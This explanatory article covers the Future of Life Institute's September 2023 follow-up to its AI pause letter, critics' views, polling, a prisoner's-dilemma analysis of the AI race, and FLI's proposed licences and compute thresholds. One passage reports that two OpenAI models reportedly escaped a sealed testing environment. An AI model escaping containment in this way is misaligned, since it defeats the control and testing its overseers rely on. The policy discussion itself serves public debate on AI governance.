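# The Future of Life Institute's September 2023 statement on the AI pause that did not happen

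## What the Future of Life Institute said in September 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. On 22 March 2023 it published an open letter (the pause letter) calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. None announced such a pause. On 21 September 2023, a day before the six months ran out, FLI issued a press release (the September statement) asking governments for registration, audits and licences. FLI and its executive director put out four other texts that month. All five appeared in the run-up to the AI Safety Summit (the Bletchley summit), which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

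### The pause letter

Five people founded FLI in 2014, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who in 2023 were its president and executive director, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The institute works on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, said in Hurst's Euronews article *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments* (2023) that the institute had become "a little bit like 'the letter organisation'".

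FLI chose GPT-4 as its yardstick. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had announced the system on 14 March 2023, eight days before the letter came out. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text how to produce text of its own, and it can also take in images. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his website, OpenAI said GPT-4 performed at a human level on various professional and academic tests but was less capable than people in many real-world situations.

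In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4. Training builds a model's abilities by running enormous quantities of data through it. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit them. (In AI policy, an audit usually means an independent examination of a model's dangers and safeguards.) If the companies did not agree to this quickly, FLI wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The letter also listed longer-term measures for developers and policymakers to work on in parallel, including new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, and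 legal liability for harm.

Within days of the open letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) clarified its proposal in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI*, posted on 31 March 2023. It said the pause would not affect products already on the market or AI research in general. It conceded that nobody could say exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. As a working measure, it suggested training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so that a pause might cover every training run above a set amount. FLI also said the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so it did not expect to finish that work by September even if the companies paused.

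The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and more than 30,000 by September. The current online version of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) shows 31,810. The total is a loose measure of expert opinion, because anyone can add a name through a form on the page, and in the first days pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting a few experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

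### The September documents

The first of the September texts was the Future of Life Institute's summit paper, *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (10 September 2023). Tegmark and Aguirre addressed it to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology minister, Michelle Donelan. They wrote that the world was still in "a race that has only accelerated" and that no company had developed the shared safety protocols the letter had called for. They also reminded the ministers of the letter's fallback clause, but ended the quotation at "governments should step in" and left out the next words, "and institute a moratorium". They did not ask for a moratorium anywhere else in the paper.

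In the rest of the document, FLI set out what it wanted governments to do instead. It drafted a declaration for the countries at the summit to adopt, under which they would meet again every six months, write national safety strategies with compulsory audits, and set up a working group to design a global AI agency. FLI advised the hosts to invite China, India and Brazil along with the Western powers, to collect safety plans from any company that attended, and to keep autonomous weapons off the agenda because other talks already covered them. It urged the United States to pass binding legislation quickly, and told Britain to look for inspiration beyond the voluntary commitments that the White House had by then obtained from leading AI companies.

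FLI published its September statement, Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), eleven days later. It was much shorter, and FLI wrote it for the press. Aguirre accused the companies of "recklessly rushing" ahead while being "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down. FLI demanded registration of large concentrations of computing power, a rigorous process for auditing powerful systems, and licences to deploy them, which developers would receive only if they first proved their systems "safe, secure, and ethical". These demands were not new. In the version that went to journalists, Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the link to the recommendations leads to *Policymaking in the Pause*, a paper that FLI had published on 12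 April.

The new material in the statement consisted of comments from eight signatories. Russell likened the world before the letter to someone who answers an email from approaching aliens with an out-of-office reply, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also compared AI to an alien arrival. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, asked for a policy framework that holds humans responsible for what AI does. Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, saw a parallel with the Manhattan Project physicists who came to fear their own invention. Tallinn wrote that the public wanted regulation even more than he had realised, and the political scientist Danielle Allen was relieved to see officials getting to work. All eight wanted some kind of action, mostly from governments, but none repeated the request for a pause.

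The remaining two, Bengio and the psychologist Gary Marcus, gave different accounts of those six months. Bengio thought the alarm over unregulated development was "the correct reaction". He praised governments and lawmakers for their "great openness to dialogue" and wanted them to follow it with swift action. Marcus saw plenty of talk and photo opportunities "but not enough action". He wrote that legislators had passed no new laws, no major company had committed to openness about its training data, and nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up.

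The two differ more in tone than on the facts, since a government can be very open to dialogue and still pass no laws. Marcus did overstate his point about laws, which was true of the United States and the European Union, whose AI Act was still a draft, but not of China. China had introduced interim rules for generative AI that summer, and FLI had mentioned them in the summit paper.

With the statement FLI released a three-page sheet for reporters and politicians, Future of Life Institute's *AI Answers Now* (2023). It consists of seven questions for AI companies, followed by quotations from their leaders and a page of polling. In condensed form, FLI asked:

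1. Could the systems you are building destroy civilisation?
2. Do you fully understand how current systems work and reach decisions?
3. What would make you pause, and how would you do it?
4. Could people use your systems to kill or injure others, and how will you prevent it?
5. Are you responsible, and legally liable, for the harm your products cause?
6. Could humanity lose control of advanced AI, and what is your plan to prevent that?
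7. Is such powerful technology compatible with democracy?

The third question is the most practical and the closest to the original letter. Several developers had said they would stop if the danger grew too great. FLI asked under what circumstances they would stop, how they would do it, and what would keep a company from moving the threshold as the company got close to it.

The quotations are weaker than the questions. FLI opened the sheet by saying that developers "acknowledge that their systems endanger human lives today", and gave biological weapons as one example. But the passage it reprinted from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes only early signs of risk in 2023 systems and a substantial risk that AI would help people carry out large-scale biological attacks in two to three years. Two other quotations were old. Sam Altman's remark about superhuman machine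 intelligence dates from February 2015, before OpenAI existed, and the one from Shane Legg of the laboratory DeepMind dates from 2009.

Aguirre made the case at greater length in *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*, an opinion article in the American political newspaper The Hill. He asked readers to imagine companies racing to build fusion reactors that work but that nobody can show to be safe. In this scenario, some reactors already leak, physicists cannot rule out a catastrophe, and one company plans to sell a do-it-yourself kit. He granted that AI, unlike a reactor, "will not itself explode", but argued that developers should bear the burden of proving it safe before release, as makers of drugs and aircraft do.

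The article went further than the statement by calling for a federal agency to keep a registry of giant AI experiments and work with chip makers on hardware safety features, and for the US government to have "at minimum" the capability to trigger a pause. Aguirre complained that "the brake pedal does not even exist", but he did not ask the government to use that power immediately. He also counted more than 3,000 experts and more than 2,000 industry leaders among the letter's 30,000 signatories.

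FLI's newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* summed up the month for subscribers after the anniversary. FLI wrote that "[a] pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. The newsletter's main addition was a warning that the Bletchley summit could go wrong in three ways: technology companies might write the legislation, the meeting might become a contest between the West and China, or the delegates might talk only about existential threats or only about current events. It also listed the interviews that Tegmark, Aguirre, Tallinn and Brakel had given to at least ten outlets around 22 September.

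### The origin of "AI corporations have not paused"

The sentence "Despite admitting the danger, aforementioned AI corporations have not paused" comes from Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024), not the September statement. FLI published the post on 22 March 2024 for the letter's first anniversary. Aguirre added that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He went on to welcome President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit, and the European Parliament's passage of the AI Act, all of which came after September 2023.

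The closest wordings from September are the summit paper's statement that the race "has only accelerated" and the newsletter's "a pause never materialized". They describe the same fact as the later sentence, so quoting that sentence under the earlier date does not mislead readers about whether the companies stopped. It does obscure a change in Aguirre's complaint. In September he objected that companies would not say when they would slow down. By March he was also criticizing the more careful developers, who in his view experimented aggressively until the danger was obvious "and only then" considered a pause. He compared this to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff, and concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside".

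### A pause by way of rules

In an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, published on 22 September, Aguirre said he was "pretty hopeful" that the British summit process was now the best bet for slowing AI down. Axios called this "a subtle reframing" of the six-month goal.

The letter had already called for governments to step in if companies would not act, and for audits, liability and the tracking of computing power. Tegmark had not given up on a pause. In Albergotti's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), an interview for the news site Semafor, he argued for an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes drug companies show that a medicine is safe and worth its risks before they sell it. He said that if politicians listened to voters there would be safety standards, "and they will cause there to be a pause".

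But FLI had reversed the order it proposed in March, when a pause was to come first and experts would write the rules while it lasted. In September it wanted the rules first, with development slowing wherever a developer could not yet meet them. Such a pause has no fixed length and need not stop everyone at once. The cut in the summit paper's quotation fits this change, since FLI still wanted governments to step in but now wanted them to regulate.

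Tegmark also told Albergotti that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause", and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing one. This may well be true, but he said it after the pause had failed to happen, and it seems at odds with the FAQ of 31 March, in which FLI called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope". The companies could have met the March request without any new laws, whereas the September demands depended on legislatures. In the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, Aguirre could tell Axios only that he hoped for legislation in 2024.

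## How supporters and critics judged the pause letter after six months

### The case that the letter worked

By September 2023 everyone agreed that the companies had carried on, but they disagreed over whether a halt had ever been the right way to judge the letter. Tegmark told Albergotti that many experts had been anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers". He said the letter changed that: the US Senate held hearings, politicians grew comfortable asking about the risks, and people far outside the technology industry joined the argument.

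Stuart Russell reached a similar verdict at a Reuters webinar that month. According to *When Push Comes to Shove in the Race for AI Systems* (Stern, 2023), he thought the letter had missed its first aim but had achieved a much greater effect by getting governments talking. He also thought six months was the wrong length. He favoured an "indefinite pause", and said AI should have to meet safety criteria just as sandwiches do.

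Axios made the same distinction. It said the campaigners had lost the battle over the pause but might be winning a longer one to slow AI down, and that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) was harsher. It said the "so-called pause was more like a firing gun", with start-ups adding chatbots to their pitches and Meta and Amazon pouring resources into AI.

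Neither outlet showed that the letter caused what came after it. ChatGPT was already famous and the public was already uneasy. In January 2023, two months before the letter, a Monmouth University poll found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. That fits Tegmark's claim that the letter released a fear people already had, but fits less well with the September statement, in which the Future of Life Institute said the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk".

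### Why no company can pause alone

FLI could also explain the companies' behaviour without assuming that their leaders were wicked, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals and does not stop the race. Tegmark described the companies to Albergotti as drivers speeding through fog towards a cliff with a lot of money just over the edge. He said many of them expect to gain enough power at the edge to turn round and stop everyone behind them.

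A game with two companies, A and B, makes the argument exact. The numbers below are invented. Each is the value of an outcome to A, excluding any harm to the public. B has the same choices and payoffs.

| Company A's choice | A's payoff if B pauses | A's payoff if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing alone. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 2 when each could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to pause does not solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise.

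A government can change the result by imposing a penalty of 2 on racing, such as a fine. Racing while the rival pauses is then worth 2, less than the 3 from pausing, and racing while the rival races is worth 0, less than the 1 from pausing. Both companies now pause whatever the other does, so neither is fined. Without a penalty, racing gains a company exactly 1 in either case, so any penalty above 1 would be enough.

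All this assumes that companies would rather pause together than race each other. Some people close to the industry thought so. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories of the letter for *Why They're Worried*, including the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, who said the companies had no wish to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They signed as employees, however, and a company's board may prefer a race to a joint pause.

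Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who signed the pause letter, doubted that developers wanted to stop. He told Struckman and Kupiec that they saw a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to deliver artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and would not let researchers or ethicists get in the way. If he is right, and both companies value a joint race at 3.5 because each thinks it has a good chance of winning, they prefer the race to a joint pause and are not stuck in a race they want to leave. The penalty of 2 may also fail to stop them, since a company whose rival races still gets 1.5 by racing and only 1 by pausing. A government might still have good reason to stop them because of the danger to everyone else.

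The real companies were also less evenly matched than A and B. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a post written soon after the letter, pointed out that a pause set at GPT-4 would mainly bind OpenAI, whose model was then thought to be the most powerful, and give other companies time to catch up. Several of those companies employed people who had signed the letter. A joint pause was therefore worth less to OpenAI, whose agreement mattered most, than to its competitors.

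### China and the reach of a penalty

The penalty must also apply to every competitor. If the government can penalize A but not B, A pauses and gets 1, while B races and gets 4. Senator Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the US Senate's AI caucus, feared this result. He told Fox News in March 2023 that unless China showed evidence of pausing too, a pause would hold back only the United States, leaving it at a "six months to a year disadvantage". He called the signatories "really bright people" but doubted that anyone could enforce their proposal abroad. Opinion in Congress did not follow party lines. Michael Bennet, a Democrat, urged caution, as did JD Vance, then a Republican senator, who was inclined to trust Musk and Wozniak because they knew the industry.

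The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made the same objection and added one about values. Richards (2023), writing for the Chamber, said it was "safe to assume" that undemocratic countries would ignore a pause and use the time to get ahead. He noted that the Chinese company Baidu had just released its own chatbot. The Chamber wanted the United States to write rules for AI with its allies while staying ahead in AI development.

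In the Albergotti interview, Tegmark answered that the China problem is "overhyped" and that lobbyists use it to derail regulation. He said China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had, because the Communist Party wants to stay in control and fears that a Chinese company will build something able to overthrow it. He argued that each government could restrain its own companies out of self-interest and then negotiate with the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear war. Aguirre told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots proves that governments can slow the release of AI if they want to.

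Rounds had asked for evidence of what China would do, and Tegmark offered a motive. Aguirre's example is closer to evidence, but it concerns releasing products, and the letter asked for a halt to training. A state that censors chatbots might still want the most powerful model for itself. Tegmark's stronger point is that the payoffs are wrong, because racing alone is not worth 4 to anyone, American or Chinese, if the winner loses control of its own system. That argument will persuade a government only once it believes in the danger.

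### Objections to the letter itself

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the letter had damaged its own cause. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling", by which he meant claiming that only they truly cared about humanity, and that this hurt their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. His point does not depend on his motives, though he had a competing business to protect. Developers' goodwill mattered less once FLI had turned to legislators, but FLI still could not ignore it. Some signatories saw the effect on developers differently. Peter Reiner, a psychiatry professor, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious".

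Other critics thought FLI had picked the wrong dangers. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argued that the letter ignored a real harm behind each speculative one. The letter warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that spreading propaganda is harder than writing it, and that the greater danger was people trusting fluent text that is wrong. The technology site CNET had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.

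The letter asked whether to automate away all jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor were more concerned that companies had trained image generators on artists' work without paying for it, and that the people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. A pause on new models would help neither group. They also doubted that anyone could contain the technology, because the know-how was widespread and a compressed model already ran on a 2020 laptop. They wanted regulators to apply product safety and consumer protection law to each application individually.

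*AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calling the letter "dripping with AI hype" that helped companies sell their products. Bender and three co-authors, whose work the letter had cited, then issued a joint statement. They agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Hendrix that he liked the idea of a pause but wanted it to cover systems already in use too.

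Tegmark replied to this camp that infighting helps the companies. Still, the two sides agreed on much. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution told Hendrix that the letter's hypotheticals had no grounding in real models, but he strongly endorsed its call for independent audits.

The charge that the letter was hype looks weaker now. AI systems are far more capable than GPT-4, and Fortune reported that the employees' letter of July 2026 followed an incident in which two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sealed testing environment. The complaint that a pause does nothing about existing products still holds. The letter evidently did not distract the public from present harms. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of some 28 surveys, found that Americans thought first of misinformation, lost jobs and surveillance, and less of losing control of AI. Critics have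 a better case that the letter distracted governments, since Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, described the Bletchley summit as "aimed specifically at frontier AI", meaning the largest and potentially riskiest models.

### Why early signatories signed

Many signatories shared the critics' worries. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions through interviews and questionnaires, and spoke to 21 signatories in person. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

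Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. They signed because they thought development was moving too fast and a famous letter would make people notice. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to alert regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.

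Their own fears were mostly about more immediate problems, including fraud, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses and the power of a few large companies. Winfield complained of "bad engineering" because developers were releasing products they did not understand. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one exception. He thought it unsafe to build anything more powerful than GPT-4 and would not accept even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

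Struckman and Kupiec admitted to a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". Three-quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and those who did may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations. But the interviews took place in the spring of 2023, during the six-month period, and Perilli was already saying that he doubted any signatory expected an immediate pause. This lends some support to Tegmark's later statement that he had never expected one, though it does not show what FLI's own leaders believed.

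### What the polls measured

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also cited public opinion, reporting in its September question sheet that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause and 4% strongly opposed it. The figures come from a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 US adults on 3 April. FLI's comparison is lopsided because the 69% combines strong and moderate support, while the 4% leaves out moderate opponents. In all, 13% opposed the pause and 18% were unsure.

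YouGov opened its question by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no opposing view. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the poll later in April with 2,444 adults, but its question mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. Support was lower, at 51%. The wording may not fully explain the difference, because YouGov also ran three versions of its question, including one that stated the case against a pause, and found 58% to 61% support in all of them.

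| Poll, 2023 | Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, with the letter described | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, later version | The same pause, without context | 58% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities | Pause on some kinds of AI research, with both sides described | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

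In every version, supporters clearly outnumbered opponents. But "some kinds of AI development" is vague, and few respondents were probably thinking of training runs larger than GPT-4's. Support for a legally enforced pause, the version closest to the moratorium in the letter's fallback clause, fell just short of a majority.

In a July poll, 82% of voters agreed that technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", according to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. Aguirre rounded the figure to 80% in FLI's September statement, which described the voters as "Americans". YouGov questioned 1,001 voters online between 18 and 21 July for the institute, which campaigns for caution. Asking people whether they agree with a statement tends to inflate agreement, but only 13% took the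 other side, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*, so the majority is too large to be a product of the wording alone.

Within days, Ipsos asked a different question and got a very different answer. *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards*, which reported a poll of 1,000 adults on 24 July, found that 48% trusted technology companies to keep their commitments on responsible AI and 42% did not. Yet 71% wanted Congress to turn those commitments into law. Some respondents evidently trusted companies to keep their commitments but still wanted a law in case they did not.

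FLI's sheet also repeated the institute's claim that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, which appears to be a mistake. AI Impacts lists two separate questions. In one, 72% favored slowing down and 12% favored going faster. In the other, 82% favored going slowly and 8% favored speeding up. The institute seems to have combined the 72% from the first question with the 8% from the second. The correct pairs show a similar lead for caution.

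FLI made two claims about expert opinion without giving the sample size, response rate or full question for either. It wrote that "half of A.I. experts" saw a 10% chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, citing a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers. The respondents who saw that chance did not necessarily expect the outcome. FLI also cited a Stanford report for the claim that 36% of AI researchers believe AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". That is a much weaker claim than saying that AI probably will cause one.

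The public was also less worried about AI than FLI's list suggests. Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and that 48% expected it to do good while 31% expected harm. In a YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Tegmark was counting on politicians to listen to their voters, but according to AI Impacts fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the country's most important problem, so a politician who ignored it in 2023 was unlikely to lose many votes.

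## The rules FLI proposed: registration, audits, licences and compute thresholds

FLI proposed its rules in six documents between April and October 2023, and the rules grew stricter over that period. In April it asked for certificates before release, and in September it asked for licences. At the end of October it added compute thresholds, under which a developer would need a government's approval before training any model with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations.

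### Certificates and risk assessments

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (April 2023), the paper behind the September statement, made seven recommendations, beginning with audits. Before a developer released a powerful general-purpose model, an accredited outside auditor would test it for unethical behaviour and for dangers such as use in weapons. The auditor would issue a certificate only if the developer had taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks and had disclosed those that remained. FLI took the idea from the "conformity assessments" in the EU's draft AI Act. It complained that a voluntary framework in the United States let companies "accept" the risks they created for society.

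FLI also wanted companies to complete a risk assessment before they could use a large amount of specialised computing power to train a model. FLI chose computing power because officials can monitor it more easily than talent, data or algorithms. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the supply chain for those chips is highly centralised. Chip suppliers and cloud providers would have to check who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. Cloud providers mattered because Chinese companies had already got round American export controls by renting chips.

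The other recommendations covered national AI agencies, liability, leaked models, research funding and labelling of synthetic content. FLI wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. It also wanted any new national AI laboratory to devote at least a quarter of its resources to safety research.

In April, FLI mentioned licences only for exporting chips. When it wrote in September that it had recommended licences for deployment, it was referring to what it had called a certificate in April. "Licence" is the stronger term, because a licence normally comes from the state, whereas a private auditor could issue the certificate.

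### Licences to train

Licensing only deployment leaves a gap, because someone can steal or misuse a model before its developer releases it. The Future of Life Institute's summit paper therefore proposed controls on training as well. Governments would map large holdings of computing power, make companies report large training runs, and then require licences for them. Outside auditors would test the finished model. If it failed, the developer could not release it, and if it later behaved dangerously, the developer would have to withdraw it immediately.

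FLI also wanted to restrict open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can run or change it. It warned that after the expensive training is done, consumer hardware can be enough to adapt a model for cyberattacks or for creating pathogens. It also proposed a global agency to advise on standards and ensure that countries followed them. FLI did not say how large a training run had to be to count as "large-scale", so no company could tell from the paper whether it needed a licence.

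Tegmark gave more detail in the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum on 24 October. Companies would register when they bought or rented large amounts of hardware, and again for each large training run. Auditors would examine the safety and security plans before training and the model before release. The developer would have to prove that the model was fit to release, and the model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its harms. For systems so far beyond human ability that nobody could control them, Tegmark wanted regulators to refuse permission until they were "absolutely certain" that the safeguards would work.

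Shortly before the Bletchley summit, FLI also wrote to congressional leaders with Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 people. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the two groups backed a tiered federal licensing scheme like the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. A developer would have to show that its system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable". An auditor can measure how often a model gives out instructions for a weapon, but people disagree about what makes a model ethical, and the two groups did not explain how a regulator should decide.

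### The four levels

FLI published its proposed thresholds on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) sorts AI systems into four levels, with duties that increase with each level. A system enters level 3 or 4 if it reaches either the capability listed for that level or the listed amount of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training.

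| Level | Training compute | Capability | Duty before training | Duty before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No trigger | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None | None |
| 2 | No trigger | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Register with the national authority | Pass safety audits by national authorities |
| 3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Get the national authority's approval for a safety plan | Get national authorities' approval for a calculation that keeps the risk of major harm below a permitted level |
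| 4 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Potential to lead to AI that does all economically valuable mental work at expert level | Get an international agency's approval for a safety plan | Get the agency to certify a formal proof of safety |

A company planning a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which falls in level 3, would submit a safety plan to the authority in its own country and wait for approval. After training, the company would calculate the probability that the model will cause major harm, including the chance of a deliberate attack. The authority in every country where people could use the model would then have to approve that calculation.

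FLI borrowed this method from aircraft, nuclear and medicine safety, but did not suggest a permitted probability. Aircraft engineers can work from decades of accident records, but a company with a new kind of model has none, so its calculation would rest largely on judgement.

Level 4 comes close to a ban. The developer would have to prove formally that its model was controllable, aligned with human values and fitted with a kill-switch that nobody could remove. Six days earlier Tegmark had told the senators that there was "still much work to be done" before researchers could reliably predict the behaviour of existing systems. Until an international agency existed, the UN Security Council would have to approve level 4 systems. Any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, so the United States and China could each have blocked the other's systems.

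The 10²⁷ FLOP figure is a compute threshold rather than a compute limit, because a developer that meets the duties may exceed it. FLI made the same distinction in the scorecard it published with the policy, which compares 17 proposals on 12 criteria and gives FLI's own policy a tick for everything except compute limits. The proposal from PauseAI, a campaign group, also got 11 ticks, including one for compute limits, but had no numerical bounds on risk. Only the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to "shut it all down" got all 12. FLI chose the criteria, so a high score means that a proposal resembles what FLI looked for, but is little evidence of whether it would work.

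FLI also brought back the pause it had dropped in September. It called for "an immediate pause" on all systems that did not meet its standards, to last while governments put the rules in place. It nevertheless ended the document with "let's not pause AI", meaning that most commercial uses could carry on.

The descriptions of the first three levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. FLI wrote that the policy allows development to continue "as long as companies consider it safe". On the scorecard, FLI credited Anthropic with specific safety measures, but not with binding registration, audits or liability. A company that races ahead under a voluntary policy faces no legal penalty, so the prisoner's dilemma remains. FLI's version would give governments the power to penalise companies that do so.

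### Whether compute tracks capability

FLI used FLOP because, as it had written in April, training compute "largely correlates" with a model's capabilities and risks. A developer can also calculate compute before training starts, which is useful to a regulator. For example, a company with 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total. It would reach 10²⁶ operations in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

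Suppose researchers find methods that produce the same capability with a sixth of the compute. The run would then take 24 days and stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, although the model would be just as dangerous. A second sixfold gain would bring the run below 10²⁵ FLOP too.

| Methods | FLOP needed | Days on 20,000 chips | Reaches 10²⁶? | Reaches 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10²⁶ | 145 | Yes | Yes |
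| 6 times as efficient | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 24 | No | Yes |
| 36 times as efficient | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 | No | No |

Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a roughly sixfold gain from better software in a single year. According to the research group Epoch AI, analysts make such estimates by measuring how fast the best models improve, comparing this with the compute used to train them, and attributing to better software the improvement that extra compute does not explain. The result depends on figures that companies usually keep secret.

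In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own could miss capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026.

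If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it would cancel out such a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months.

Compute can still be a useful warning sign despite these figures. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called them "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because developers might soon train dangerous models on chips that nobody is watching. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods were about three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take about 10²⁶ operations, which is FLI's threshold for level 3. These are guesses, but there is a gap between most models and the most dangerous ones. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration,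 put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The worked example also assumes that efficiency gains are the same for training runs of every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented illustration, a new technique makes a small run only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A developer far below the threshold would therefore catch up more slowly than in the table.

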